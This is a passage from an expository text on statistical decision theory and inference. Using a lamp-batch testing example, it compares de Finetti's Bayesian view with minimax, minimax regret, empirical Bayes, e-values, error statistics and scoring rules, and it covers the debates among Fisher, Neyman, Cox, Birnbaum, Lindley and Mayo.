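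Duanmu and Roy (2021), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, removed the condition on losses. They used nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematical logic that adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. A rule whose expected loss is finite in every state is extended admissible if and only if, for some prior that may use these added numbers, its expected loss is within an infinitely small amount of the best for that prior. In the weighing example, *K* can be infinitely large, which makes 1 / (*K* + 1) infinitely small.

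These repairs fix the mathematics, but the opinions they correspond to are very odd. A prior spread evenly over all numbers gives probability zero to every finite range, so anyone who held it would be certain, before looking at the scale, that the object did not weigh between 0 grams and a million tonnes. No cook holds that opinion about flour, but the cook's report is still sensible, because starting from any roughly realistic opinion would change it by only a fraction of a gram.

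The repaired theorem also does not support de Finetti's 1974 claim that "Bayesian" and "admissible" are synonyms. In the 1950s Charles Stein found that reporting the readings is inadmissible when estimating three or more such quantities at once. Pulling all the readings slightly towards a fixed point gives a smaller total expected loss, whatever the true values. The improvement shrinks towards zero as the true values move away from that point, and the evenly spread prior puts probability 1 beyond any given distance from it. Heath and Sudderth note that the readings are therefore still Bayes for this prior, even though another rule is better in every state. De Finetti could reply that real problems have finitely many states, a simplification he called harmless. But he would then have to give up the infinite lotteries he used to defend finite additivity, or admit that a coherent person may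 use an inadmissible rule in infinite problems.

### Minimax

Admissibility leaves the decision maker with many rules. To choose among them without a prior, Wald suggested minimax, which selects the rule whose largest risk is smallest. He came to see the statistician as playing a game against Nature, which chooses the state of the world.

If the maker whose profit is 5,000 dollars withholds the batch after two or more failures, his risk is 1,321 dollars for a good batch and 2,712 dollars for a bad one. He can reduce the larger risk by sometimes withholding after a single failure. If he does so with probability 0.36, both risks are 1,995 dollars, and no rule has a smaller maximum risk.

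This rule is Bayes for a prior probability of 0.48 that the batch is bad. Statisticians call this the least favourable prior, because the lowest expected loss that any rule can achieve is larger under it than under any other prior. *What Finite Additivity Can Add to Decision Theory* proves that if finitely additive priors are allowed and losses cannot fall below some limit, a least favourable prior exists and every minimax rule is Bayes for it.

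De Finetti objected that the implied prior changes with the losses. If withholding a good batch costs only 1,000 dollars, the minimax rule is the Bayes rule for a prior of 0.33 instead of 0.48, though nothing about the lamps has changed. He warned that decisions based on conflicting opinions like these can be inadmissible when taken together, even if each is admissible alone.

The lamp example supports his argument. Suppose the maker can sell half of the batch at home and half abroad. In either market, selling bad lamps costs him 10,000 dollars. Withholding good ones costs him 5,000 at home and 1,000 abroad. If he applies minimax to each market separately, his total risk is 1,995 + 666 = 2,661 dollars, whether the batch is good or bad. Suppose instead that he never sells abroad, and that at home he always withholds the lamps if two or more fail and withholds them with probability 0.10 if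 exactly one fails. His total risk is then about 2,509 dollars if the batch is good and 2,513 if it is bad. Applying minimax separately means acting on two different opinions about the same batch, which raises his risk by about 150 dollars in either case.

A defender of minimax can answer that the maker should have treated the two markets as one problem. Minimax would then have led him to almost exactly the better plan. But he would have to stop selling abroad because of the terms he gets at home, and a third decision about the same batch could change his choices in both markets. A maker who uses the same prior throughout can make each decision separately.

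### Minimax regret

Savage suggested in 1951 that people should count only the loss they could have avoided. The regret of an action is its loss minus the smallest loss of any available action in the same state. For the lamps, regret equals loss, because the maker loses nothing by taking the right action.

Using minimax regret instead of minimax makes a large difference in medicine. A doctor choosing between two treatments has to allow for the possibility that neither cures anybody. Every rule then has the same worst case, so minimax gives her no reason to look at the results of a trial. Her regret in that case is zero, because the other treatment would have done no better. Minimax regret therefore depends only on the cases where her choice matters.

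The American economist Charles Manski has defended minimax regret for choices made without prior probabilities. He argues that doctors often have no prior they trust, but can still judge a rule by the probability that it picks the worse treatment, multiplied by how much worse that treatment is.

Suppose a trial gave each treatment to 100 patients and about half recovered. If the doctor prescribes whichever did better, her regret is greatest when the treatments really differ by about 5 percentage points. She then has a 0.23 probability of picking the worse one and loses, on average, 1.2 recoveries per hundred patients. If she instead keeps the old treatment unless the new one passes the usual 5% significance test, her regret is greatest when the new one is really about 12 points better. She then has a 0.62 probability of keeping the old one and loses, on average, 7.3 recoveries per hundred.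 This comparison is a good argument against letting the test choose the treatment, and it uses no prior probabilities.

De Finetti's objection still applies, though less severely. Prescribing whichever treatment did better is also the Bayes rule for any prior that treats the two alike. If the new treatment has side effects as bad as losing three recoveries per hundred, minimax regret moves the cut-off to a 3-point advantage, which matches the Bayes rule for a prior centred on 3 points. But a doctor's opinion of how many people a drug cures should not depend on its side effects. The only prior that fits every such cut-off is a flat one, under which a difference of 40 points is as plausible as one of 2. A doctor who has seen ten similar drugs make little difference has reason to think the smaller difference more plausible.

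Choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret also lets a rejected option change the choice between the others. Suppose wheat earns a farmer nothing in a dry year and 10,000 pounds in a wet one, while barley earns 6,000 and 5,000. His largest regret is 6,000 with wheat and 5,000 with barley, so he sows barley. Now suppose he can also grow rice, which loses 5,000 in a dry year and earns 12,000 in a wet one. Barley's largest regret rises to 7,000, because in a wet year he could have grown rice. Wheat's is still 6,000 and rice's is 11,000, so he switches from barley to wheat. Anyone who gave a probability to a wet year and compared expected earnings would rank wheat and barley the same way with or without the rice.

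### Taking the prior from other batches

Neyman was more excited by an idea of the American statistician Herbert Robbins, who in 1950 considered many separate problems of the same form. In each, an unknown quantity is either −1 or +1, and the statistician must decide which from one measurement with a normal error of standard deviation 1. If both mistakes matter equally, the best test for a single problem is to go by the sign of the measurement, which is wrong 16% of the time. Robbins decided all the cases together, using the average of all the measurements to set the cut-off instead of fixing it at zero. With many cases, his error rate is 7% if a tenth of the quantities are +1, and 16% if half are.

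The maker can similarly estimate a prior from his samples. A sample of 25 lamps contains on average 1 failure if the batch is good and 2.5 if it is bad. If a thousand samples average 1.15 failures, about a tenth of the batches must be bad. He can then use 0.10 as his prior without consulting his own opinion.

Neyman conceded that some people might find the procedure "revolting", because the verdict on one manufacturer's shoes would depend on samples of his competitors' shoes. He still recommended it to large buyers, who care about their total number of mistakes. De Finetti could not see the point of the related method that Robbins called empirical Bayes, and tentatively suggested that it might be his own method in another form. A manufacturer who judges his batches exchangeable already learns about the next one from the earlier ones, and this works well for a single factory. When the lots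 come from unrelated factories, Robbins' method still reduces the buyer's total errors, but somebody has to judge which lots belong together before it is useful for assessing any one of them.

### Betting against a hypothesis

The American statistician Glenn Shafer proposed in 2021 reporting a test as the result of a bet. The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the possible outcomes determine fair odds. A sceptic stakes a dollar at those odds, and the amount he ends up with measures the evidence against the hypothesis.

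To bet against the hypothesis that the batch is good, the maker can buy a one-dollar ticket that pays the likelihood ratio in dollars, which is 3.78 after three failures and 26.9 after five. The price is fair because the ticket pays a dollar on average if the batch is good. Each payment multiplied by its probability in a good batch equals the probability of the same result in a bad batch, and these probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call the payment an e-value, and they allow any ticket that never pays a negative amount and pays at most a dollar on average if the hypothesis is true. Under the hypothesis, such a ticket pays 20 dollars or more with probability at most 1/20, because otherwise its average payment would exceed a dollar. The maker can therefore keep alpha below 5% by withholding the batch when the ticket pays at least 20 dollars. He then needs five failures to withhold it,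 compared with four under the usual test.

In return he can decide whether to continue testing after seeing the results so far. If three of the first 25 lamps fail, he can stake his 3.78 dollars on another 25. If five of those fail, he has about 101 dollars, and the guarantee holds even though he continued only because the first result interested him.

Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, showed that the losses may also change after the test. He compared e-values with p-values. A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose a health authority can vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40, or the whole population. If the vaccine does not work well enough, these actions lose 20, 100 and 500 units, and the authority wants its expected loss in that case to be at most 1. It seems natural to take the most drastic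 action whose loss, multiplied by the p-value, is at most 1. This means vaccinating the over-60s when the p-value is at most 0.05, the over-40s at 0.01 and everybody at 0.002. But the expected loss is then

0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6,

which is well over the limit. If officials decide which actions to consider only after seeing the data, the figure can reach 3 in a similar example, and with more actions it can grow without bound.

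With an e-value, the authority takes the most drastic action whose loss is no larger than the e-value. When the hypothesis is true, the e-value averages at most 1, so the authority's expected loss is also at most 1, no matter who chooses the options or when. The maker can use the same rule to limit his expected loss from good batches to 100 dollars. After four failures he can give up a profit of up to 1,007 dollars, and after six, up to 7,163 dollars. If a customer changes the price after the test, he can apply the rule to the new price.

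Grünwald also proved a counterpart to Wald's theorem. Among rules with this guarantee, every rule that cannot be improved comes from some e-value, and under mild conditions the reverse holds too. So a person who refuses to choose a prior still has to choose an e-value. A maker who expects bad batches to have 20% defective lamps instead of 10% will want a different one. If he is mistaken, he will detect bad batches less often, but the guarantee for good ones still holds. Decisions based on a mistaken prior have no such guarantee, which makes e-values attractive to a regulator who does not trust the maker's opinions.

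De Finetti's bettor names his own odds, which reveal what he believes. Shafer's bettor takes the odds from the hypothesis and tries to get rich, and if he succeeds, people doubt the hypothesis. Their doubt depends on being practically certain that nobody gets rich at fair odds, which is Cournot's principle again, and de Finetti would ask whose certainty this is. After three failures, de Finetti's maker has a probability of 0.486 that the batch is bad. Without a prior, the maker has no such probability, only the 3.78 dollars from his bets.

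Grünwald calculates that, for the average of normal measurements, the guarantee makes a 95% interval from e-values about 1.4 times as wide as the usual one. For many problems, nobody has yet worked out a good e-value. By his own prior of 0.20, the maker whose profit is 1,000 dollars does best to withhold the batch after one or more failures, a rule with a risk of 640 dollars for a good batch. If he instead uses the likelihood-ratio ticket with 640 dollars as his limit, he will withhold only after three or more failures, which raises his expected loss under that prior from 655 to 1,135 dollars. A ticket that pays 1.56 dollars after any failure and nothing otherwise would give him back his own rule, but he would need his prior to know to buy it.

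## Whether a scientific conclusion is a decision

The lamp maker has to decide whether to ship his batch, but a geneticist who reports that two genes lie on the same chromosome has no such choice to make, and she cannot know who will read her report or what they will do with it. Many statisticians who accepted decision theory for factories denied that it applies to conclusions like hers. If they are right, de Finetti's program can replace the tests that manufacturers use, but not most of the tests in scientific journals.

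### Fisher against "inductive behaviour"

Neyman introduced the term "inductive behaviour" in the 1930s for the way people adjust their actions to observations. He wanted it to replace "inductive reasoning", which he thought was a misnomer. Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, argued for this with an example from Fisher's handbook. Fisher used counts of mice from four kinds of cross to test whether four coat types occurred in the same proportions in every cross. The test gave a p-value below 0.01, and Fisher wrote that the differences were "not fortuitous".

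Neyman pointed out that this does not follow, because about one such experiment in a hundred would give a p-value that small even if the proportions were the same. On his account, Fisher had imagined several hypotheses, deduced what the data should look like under each, and then resolved to treat the differences as real until further notice. Neyman called this last step an act of will. In his 1950 textbook, he wrote that to accept a hypothesis "means only to decide to take action A rather than action B" (quoted in Lehmann 1995, *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy*).

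In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) angrily blamed "misapprehensions" for the attempt to turn significance tests into decisions in Wald's sense, and suggested that mathematicians without contact with the natural sciences were easily misled. A manufacturer can calculate what a mistake will cost, but Fisher argued that nobody can put a loss on a mistaken scientific conclusion, because research adds to public knowledge and nobody can foresee how people will use it. He also associated the decision view with Soviet five-year plans. Egon Pearson replied in the same year, in *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality*, that the view had not come from Russia and that the original heresy was "a Pearson one".

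Pearson did not share Neyman's view. Mayo (1992) argues that he never saw tests as mere routines for accepting and rejecting. In notes that Birnbaum printed, Pearson wrote in 1974 that his outlook in the 1920s and 1930s had been "evidential", and that he and Neyman had suffered from the way people concentrated on behaviour. Even Neyman did not keep to his own rule. In a 1961 paper on clusters of galaxies, he and his colleagues wrote that there was "strong evidence" that some clusters were unstable. They could not act on the galaxies, but they still needed to describe what the observations showed. Lehmann, a former student of Neyman's, concluded that Neyman had carried his argument too far.

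### Cox and Tukey

The British statistician David Cox drew the distinction more calmly in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958). He defined a statistical inference as a statement about a population, made from observations, with a measure of its uncertainty. An inference concerns what we may conclude from the data, while a decision also requires losses and prior information. Cox agreed that it is irrational to act without considering both, but he thought it useful to settle first what the data show, since people agree about that more easily. Sometimes the data hardly help, and sometimes they are so strong that only people with extreme opinions or losses remain in doubt. After five failures among the 25 lamps, for example, the likelihood ratio is 27, and nearly any maker would withhold the batch.

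Cox also showed that the long-run success of a rule can be a poor guide to what a particular set of data means. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to choose between a crude instrument and one that is a hundred times as precise. It wants to know whether a quantity is zero or twice the crude instrument's standard error. If it rejects zero whenever the reading exceeds 1.64 standard errors of the instrument in use, alpha is 5% for each instrument, and the laboratory detects a real effect 82% of the time. If it instead rejects zero above 1.28 standard errors with the crude instrument and above 5 with the precise one, alpha is 10% for the crude instrument and practically zero for the precise one. Alpha still averages 5%, but the laboratory detects a real effect 88% of the time.

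A person who cares only about the long run should prefer this second rule. But a researcher who got a reading from the crude instrument would then report an error rate of 5%, even though the rule errs 10% of the time with that instrument, because the coin might have landed the other way. Cox thought this was clearly wrong for anyone who wants to learn from the data in hand. The example is a stronger objection to Neyman's position than to de Finetti's, because the likelihood ratio for a crude reading does not depend on which other instrument the coin might have chosen, so a person who uses Bayes' theorem automatically ignores the coin.

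In a 1955 dinner talk, published in 1960, the American statistician John Tukey worried about attempts to bring all of statistics under decision theory. For Tukey, to decide is to act for the present as if something were true, while to conclude is to accept a statement until unusually strong evidence turns up against it. Other researchers then build on the conclusion in circumstances its author never considered. Birnbaum reports that Tukey also stressed that a conclusion needs more than strong statistical evidence. The researcher must judge whether the statistical model fits the situation and whether the result agrees with what people already know.

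Lakens (2022), in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, remarks that Tukey need not have worried, since most statistics textbooks in the social sciences do not discuss decision theory. The political scientist Justin Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, found the distinction between conclusions and decisions clear enough as a description, but could not see how it should lead to different methods. His complaint is fair, because anyone who accepts a conclusion has to settle how strong the evidence must be, and the obvious reason to demand strong evidence is that a wrong conclusion does harm.

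### Whether scientists accept hypotheses at all

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

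Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, used the same argument to attack Rudner's premise. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he considered a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A probability of 0.999 might be high enough to vaccinate monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe does not specify who will receive it. A scientific law bears on countless choices with different consequences, so no single probability can be high enough for all of them. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them. He supported this by quoting de Finetti's 1951 objection to the word "accept."

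Rudner had foreseen this answer. He replied that a scientist who states that a hypothesis has probability *p* is accepting another hypothesis, that the first has probability *p*. This reply works against someone who thinks the evidence fixes one correct probability, which the scientist may get wrong, but not against de Finetti, for whom the maker's 0.486 is an opinion and not a guess at an unknown number.

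Value judgements still affect how that number is reached. The maker got 0.486 by assuming that a batch has either 4% or 10% defective lamps and that his tester works. He could have checked both assumptions further but decided it was not worth the trouble. A vaccine manufacturer should check for much longer, because a mistake could kill children. Jeffrey's scientist can leave the final action to others, but needs some idea of what depends on a probability to decide how carefully to prepare it.

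Assigning probabilities to everything also creates a practical problem. Researchers constantly take earlier results for granted. If a calculation relied on twenty of them, and the researcher treated each as only probable, there would be 2²⁰, or more than a million, combinations of true and false results to consider.

In a 1960 paper and his book *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the American philosopher Isaac Levi defended the view that scientists accept hypotheses. He agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis is a choice with something at stake, but held that the stakes come from the scientist's aim of finding an answer that is both true and informative. "The batch is good or bad" is certainly true but uninformative.

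In the simplest version of Levi's rule, the value of accepting a statement is 1 − *qM* if it is true and −*qM* if it is false. *M* is the share of the possible answers that the statement leaves open, and *q*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how willing the scientist is to risk error for information. The expected value is *P* − *qM*, where *P* is the probability of the statement. With two possible answers, the scientist accepts one when the probability of the other is below *q*/2, and otherwise suspends judgement. If the maker chooses *q* = 0.5 and starts from his prior of 0.20, his conclusions do not match his actions.

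| Lamps that fail, of 25 | Probability that the batch is bad | Conclusion by Levi's rule | Action if the profit is 5,000 dollars | Action if the profit is 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Good | Market | Market |
| 1 | 0.12 | Good | Market | Withhold |
| 2 | 0.26 | None | Market | Withhold |
| 3 | 0.49 | None | Withhold | Withhold |
| 4 | 0.72 | None | Withhold | Withhold |
| 5 | 0.87 | Bad | Withhold | Withhold |

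After one failure, the maker with the smaller profit concludes that the batch is good but sensibly withholds it, because a 0.12 chance of losing 10,000 dollars is too much to risk for a profit of 1,000. De Finetti could ask what the conclusion adds to the 0.12. If the maker treated "good" as settled, he would market the batch, which has the larger expected loss. Otherwise, "good" only means that the probability of a bad batch is below 0.25. A defender of Levi can answer that the conclusion is useful because investigators can take it for granted in their next investigation. It is useful in that way, but somebody must still choose *q*, and colleagues who are more afraid of error will draw fewer conclusions from the same probabilities.

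### The Lindley–Savage argument

In 1955, Dennis Lindley and Savage tried to persuade the followers of Neyman and Pearson with an argument from within their own theory. It concerns a tester who refuses to use priors or losses and ranks tests only by their two error rates, alpha and beta. The pair (0.1, 0) denotes a test with an alpha of 0.1 and a beta of 0.

Suppose the tester thinks tests with error rates (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are equally good. If he tosses a fair coin to decide which to use, this procedure should be as good as either test, since he does not mind which he gets. Its error rates are the averages, (0.05, 0.05). If he judges tests only by their error rates, he must therefore rank every (0.05, 0.05) test equal to the other two. With a biased coin, the same reasoning covers every pair of error rates on the straight line between (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1).

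A coin toss can also decide between each of these tests and a third, say (0.3, 0.3). Tossing between (0.1, 0) and the third test gives (0.2, 0.15), and tossing between (0, 0.1) and the third gives (0.15, 0.2). The tester should find these equally good too, since they differ only in which of two equally good tests he may get. The line between them is parallel to the first. By varying the third test and the coin's bias, Lindley and Savage covered the whole graph of error rates with parallel lines, each joining tests that the tester ranks equal.

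The tester therefore ranks tests by alpha + *w* × beta, with one fixed *w*. A person with a prior and losses ranks them the same way, with a *w* that combines the prior odds and the losses. Savage told such testers that each was "a Bayesian, whether you thought you wanted to be or not". His argument goes further than Wald's theorem, under which each admissible rule has a *w*, but the *w* can differ between experiments.

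The usual 5% limit breaks this requirement, because it implies a much larger *w* for a test of 500 lamps than for a test of 25. A maker who regularly runs both tests can lower both of his average error rates by using a stricter limit for the large sample and a looser one for the small.

### Birnbaum's counterexample and the replies

The American statistician Allan Birnbaum accepted the argument for the lamp maker but not for the geneticist. He distinguished deciding *to* do something from deciding *that* something is true or well supported. When a geneticist rejects the hypothesis that two genes are unlinked, she is interpreting evidence. Birnbaum thought her full report should be "reject the first hypothesis in favour of the second, with these values of alpha and beta". He proposed that, under any sound concept of evidence, researchers should seldom find strong evidence against a hypothesis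 when it is true, and should find it much more often when the alternative is true.

Birnbaum imagined a system of genes that geneticists have nearly finished mapping. They have strong but inconclusive evidence for the position of every gene except one, which is on either chromosome 1 or chromosome 2. Birnbaum would prefer a (0.05, 0.05) test to decide between them, because he thought it guaranteed strong evidence either way. A (0.1, 0) test might reject chromosome 1 with an alpha of 0.1, which he considered weak evidence. By symmetry, he would rank (0, 0.1) equal to (0.1, 0). He would therefore prefer (0.05, 0.05) to two tests he ranks equally, which the Lindley–Savage argument forbids. If the evidence for all the other genes were conclusive, he might prefer either of the other tests, because each offers some chance of completing the map with certainty.

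Lindley (1977) answered in the same issue of the journal *Synthese* with *The Distinction between Inference and Decision*, which denied that a (0.05, 0.05) test guarantees strong evidence. Suppose a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under the first hypothesis, and anywhere between 0.9 and 1.9 under the second. Rejecting the first hypothesis above 0.95 makes both error rates 0.05. A reading of 0.99 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it is no evidence for either, but the test still rejects the first. A reading of 1.01 is impossible under the first hypothesis and so refutes it. Birnbaum's report would be the same for both readings.

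Lindley's other example has three possible results. Under the first hypothesis, the results 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and under the second they have probabilities 0, 0.1 and 0.9. A result of 1 is therefore uninformative and the others are conclusive. A tester who rejects the first hypothesis after a 1 or a 2 has error rates of (0.1, 0), and one who rejects it only after a 2 has (0, 0.1). To get (0.05, 0.05), a tester tosses a coin whenever the result is 1. Someone with Birnbaum's preference would favour this test, although the coin has nothing to do with either hypothesis.

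Birnbaum could escape the argument by saying that he would not count the coin-toss test as a source of strong evidence, because he would know when the coin had decided the result. But his judgement would then depend on more than the error rates alpha and beta, as the British geneticist and statistician Cedric Smith pointed out in *The analogy between decision and inference*. Smith thought nobody should have assumed that only the error rates matter. Lindley agreed, and conceded that his and Savage's argument was irrelevant, since it assumed that error rates were the right way to judge a test. He preferred the general argument from coherence, which does not involve them.

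The American statistician John Pratt criticized one of Birnbaum's own examples, in which Birnbaum regarded a rejection with error rates of 0.06 and 0.08 as strong evidence. In *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'*, Pratt (1977) described a measurement that only just passes the cut-off of such a test and is only 1.25 times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. The lamp maker's rule has a similar fault, because it treats three failures and five alike. Pratt also argued that Birnbaum's solution weakens Neyman and Pearson's theory, because if scientists do not really reject anything, it is unclear why the probability of rejecting should matter so much to them.

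Birnbaum was right that the geneticist is not in the maker's position, but his measure of evidence fails in these examples. The likelihood ratio gives a sensible answer in all of them. But the geneticist still needs prior opinions to use it, because most real hypotheses are less definite than the ones in these examples. Three failures are 3.8 times as probable with 10% defective lamps as with 4%, but only 0.4 times as probable with 30% as with 4%. If "bad" means any percentage above 4%, the likelihood ratio for "bad" depends on how probable each percentage was before the test.

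### Treating a report as an act

Lindley kept inference and decision apart, as de Finetti did in his 1977 lecture. Every decision that depends on the same unknown quantity uses the same posterior distribution, so a scientist can calculate that distribution without knowing what anyone will do with it. But Lindley wrote in *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000) that inference is of value only if people can use it.

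In 1979 the Spanish statistician José Bernardo proposed treating the report as the action. The scientist chooses a probability distribution to publish, and its utility depends on which answer turns out to be true. Bernardo required that scientists do best by publishing what they believe, and that the utility depend only on the probability they gave to the true answer. These two conditions practically determine the formula for the utility.

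Let *f*(*q*) be the utility of having given the true answer a probability of *q*. A scientist whose actual probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on chooses reported probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ and so on to make the sum of *pᵢf*(*qᵢ*) as large as possible. At the best report, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so *pᵢf*′(*qᵢ*) is the same for every answer. If honesty is always best, this must hold when each *qᵢ* equals *pᵢ*. With three or more possible answers, it can hold for all beliefs only if *p f*′(*p*) is a constant *a*. Then

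*f*(*p*) = *a* log *p* + *b*,

which is the logarithmic score. With only two answers, other rules also pass, including de Finetti's quadratic penalty.

On this scale, the value of an experiment is the improvement in score that the scientist expects from it, which equals what communication engineers call information. With logarithms to base 2, the maker with a prior of 0.20 expects a score of −0.722 without a test and −0.566 after testing 25 lamps, a gain of 0.156 bits. A test of 14 lamps has an expected gain of 0.093 bits. It was worth nothing to the maker whose profit is 1,000 dollars, but it has value for someone who only wants to know about the lamps.

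Mark Schervish connected such scores with ordinary decisions in 1989. Every choice between marketing and withholding has a break-even probability *c*. The maker should withhold the batch if he thinks it is bad with a probability above *c*, which is 1/11 when his profit is 1,000 dollars and 1/3 when it is 5,000. Set the loss from withholding a good batch at *c* and from marketing a bad one at 1 − *c*, which gives this break-even point. Now suppose the maker publishes a probability *x*, and many people with different values of *c* rely on it. If the batch is bad, everyone whose *c* is above *x* will have marketed it. Spreading *c* evenly from 0 to 1, their average loss is

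∫ₓ¹ (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *x*)²/2.

If the batch is good, everyone whose *c* is below *x* has withheld it, and the average loss is *x*²/2. These losses are half of de Finetti's quadratic penalties. Weighting each *c* by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) instead gives the logarithmic score. Schervish proved that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for an event is an average of this kind over decisions between two options.

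This is the best answer to Fisher's complaint that nobody can foresee how people will use a result. The scientist does not need to foresee a particular use, because the score averages over many uses, but somebody must choose their weights. A scientist who believes that a vaccine is contaminated with probability 0.0001, but reports 0.01, harms only people whose break-even point lies between those numbers. This misstatement is about a hundredth as bad as reporting 0.6 for a belief of 0.5 under the quadratic penalty, and nearly half as bad under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score seems better for vaccines, but that is because decisions about vaccines often depend on small probabilities, which is a fact about consequences.

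When a scientist publishes a complete probability distribution, calling this a decision changes only the name, because under any strictly proper score the scientist expects to do best by reporting the distribution they believe. The choice of score matters when the scientist is deciding between experiments, or when somebody compares two scientists' forecasts. It also determines how much expected score a scientist loses by rounding or simplifying the report.

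Cox had already answered the claim that every inference is a decision to make some statement. He noted that decision theory starts from a list of possible decisions, whereas a main problem of inference is working out which kinds of statement are useful and what they mean. Bernardo's result assumes a scientist who has already agreed to report probabilities, so it gives someone who reports error rates no reason to stop doing so. Later, Cox (1978) recommended formulating problems at different depths. The shallowest is a significance test that specifies only the hypothesis under test, which is enough, for example, to reveal a faulty lamp tester. The deepest is a Bayesian decision analysis with a full model, a list of decisions, a prior and utilities.

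### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos have developed the fullest alternative, which they call error statistics. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (2006), they argue that error probabilities matter because they measure how well a test has probed a claim, rather than because they limit mistakes in the long run. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false.

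The fertiliser trial showed a gain of 0.10 tonnes a hectare with a standard error of 0.03, and the farmer needed 0.15 to break even. If the true gain were only 0.05, the trial would have shown less than 0.10 with probability 0.95, so the claim that the gain exceeds 0.05 passes with a severity of 0.95. If the true gain were 0.15, the trial would have shown more than 0.10 with probability 0.95, so the claim that the gain is below 0.15 passes with the same severity. Reporting both results is much more useful to a farmer than reporting "significant", and it avoids the mistake of treating any real effect as a large one. A person who had no strong opinion beforehand would also give each claim a posterior probability of 0.95, though Mayo and Spanos do not regard severity as the probability of a claim.

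The difference matters when there is good prior information. After three failures, the claim that a batch has more than 4% defective lamps passes with a severity of 0.92. If only one batch in a thousand is bad, and bad means 10% defective, the probability that this one is bad is about 0.004. Mayo replies to such cases that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, and that a well-tested claim may be improbable. She also denies that the share of bad batches in a factory, or of true hypotheses in some collection, measures the evidence for one of them. Her argument is persuasive for a theory of gravity, since nobody knows of a population of theories from which it came, but not for the lamps. If a maker ignored the rate of one in a thousand, nearly every batch he withheld would be good.

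The two sides also disagree about whether results that did not happen should matter. Suppose the hypothesis is that success and failure are equally probable, and an experimenter reports nine successes and three failures. If he had planned 12 trials, the probability of at least nine successes is 0.073. If he had planned to stop at the third failure, the probability of at least nine successes by then is 0.033. A test with a 5% limit therefore rejects the hypothesis only under the second plan. The likelihood ratio between the hypothesis and any rival probability of success is the same under both plans, and Lindley saw no reason why the experimenter's intentions should count.

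Error statisticians answer that an experimenter's intentions matter because choosing when to stop can rig a test. Someone who checks the usual 5% test after every observation, and stops as soon as it rejects, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. A Bayesian who gives that exact hypothesis a substantial prior probability has some protection, because strong likelihood ratios against a true hypothesis are rare whatever the stopping rule. But a Bayesian who spreads the prior evenly over all values, as many do for convenience, is also certain to find the true value outside their 95% interval at some point if they keep sampling. So error statisticians are right to ask about the stopping rule whenever they do not trust the prior.

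In 2022 Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers tried to give a Bayesian account of severity. They objected that Mayo's measure neglects the research context and how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. On their account, a test is severe when a hypothesis makes a risky prediction. Bayesian comparison reflects this because a precise prediction that comes true raises the likelihood ratio more than a vague one. This captures part of what Mayo wants, but it does not penalise an experimenter for stopping data collection when the results look favourable.

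Duygu Uygun Tunç, Mehmet Necip Tunç and Daniël Lakens defended yes-or-no claims in 2023. They argued that a graded probability cannot contradict a theory, so scientists need a rule, fixed in advance, for turning data into definite statements that can contradict one. A definite claim also gives critics something to attack. Such a claim is a conclusion in Tukey's sense, with a community of critics to withdraw it if it fails. De Finetti would answer that forecasters already lose enough credibility when events they gave a probability of 0.95 keep failing to happen. Scientists who publish "the batch is bad" can also report how many items failed, so that a reader with different losses can ignore the verdict and use the data.

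## Deciding and reporting when people disagree

A reader who knows how many lamps failed can work out a probability from their own prior. But sometimes people with different priors have to agree on one rule. Suppose the maker and the buyer sign a contract, before any test, that fixes how many failures among 25 lamps will cancel a sale. The maker gives a batch a 0.10 probability of being bad, and the buyer gives it 0.50. Both accept that withholding a good batch costs 5,000 dollars and marketing a bad one costs 10,000.

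In 1951, de Finetti proposed treating decisions by people who disagree as a "multisubjective" problem. One decision rule is better than another for a group if every member, using their own prior, expects a smaller loss from it. The group should then consider only rules that no other rule beats in this sense.

| Withhold from | Maker's expected loss | Buyer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures (always) | 4,500 | 2,500 |
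| 1 failure | 2,950 | 1,958 |
| 2 failures | 1,460 | 2,017 |
| 3 failures | 881 | 2,877 |
| 4 failures | 838 | 3,859 |
| 5 failures | 915 | 4,517 |
| Never | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The maker and the buyer both expect to lose less with a limit of four failures than with five or with no limit. Both also prefer a limit of one to withholding every batch. That leaves limits from one to four, the limits that would suit people with priors between 0.10 and 0.50. Someone with a prior of 0.30 would choose two. De Finetti's criterion does not determine which of the four to use, so they still have to bargain.

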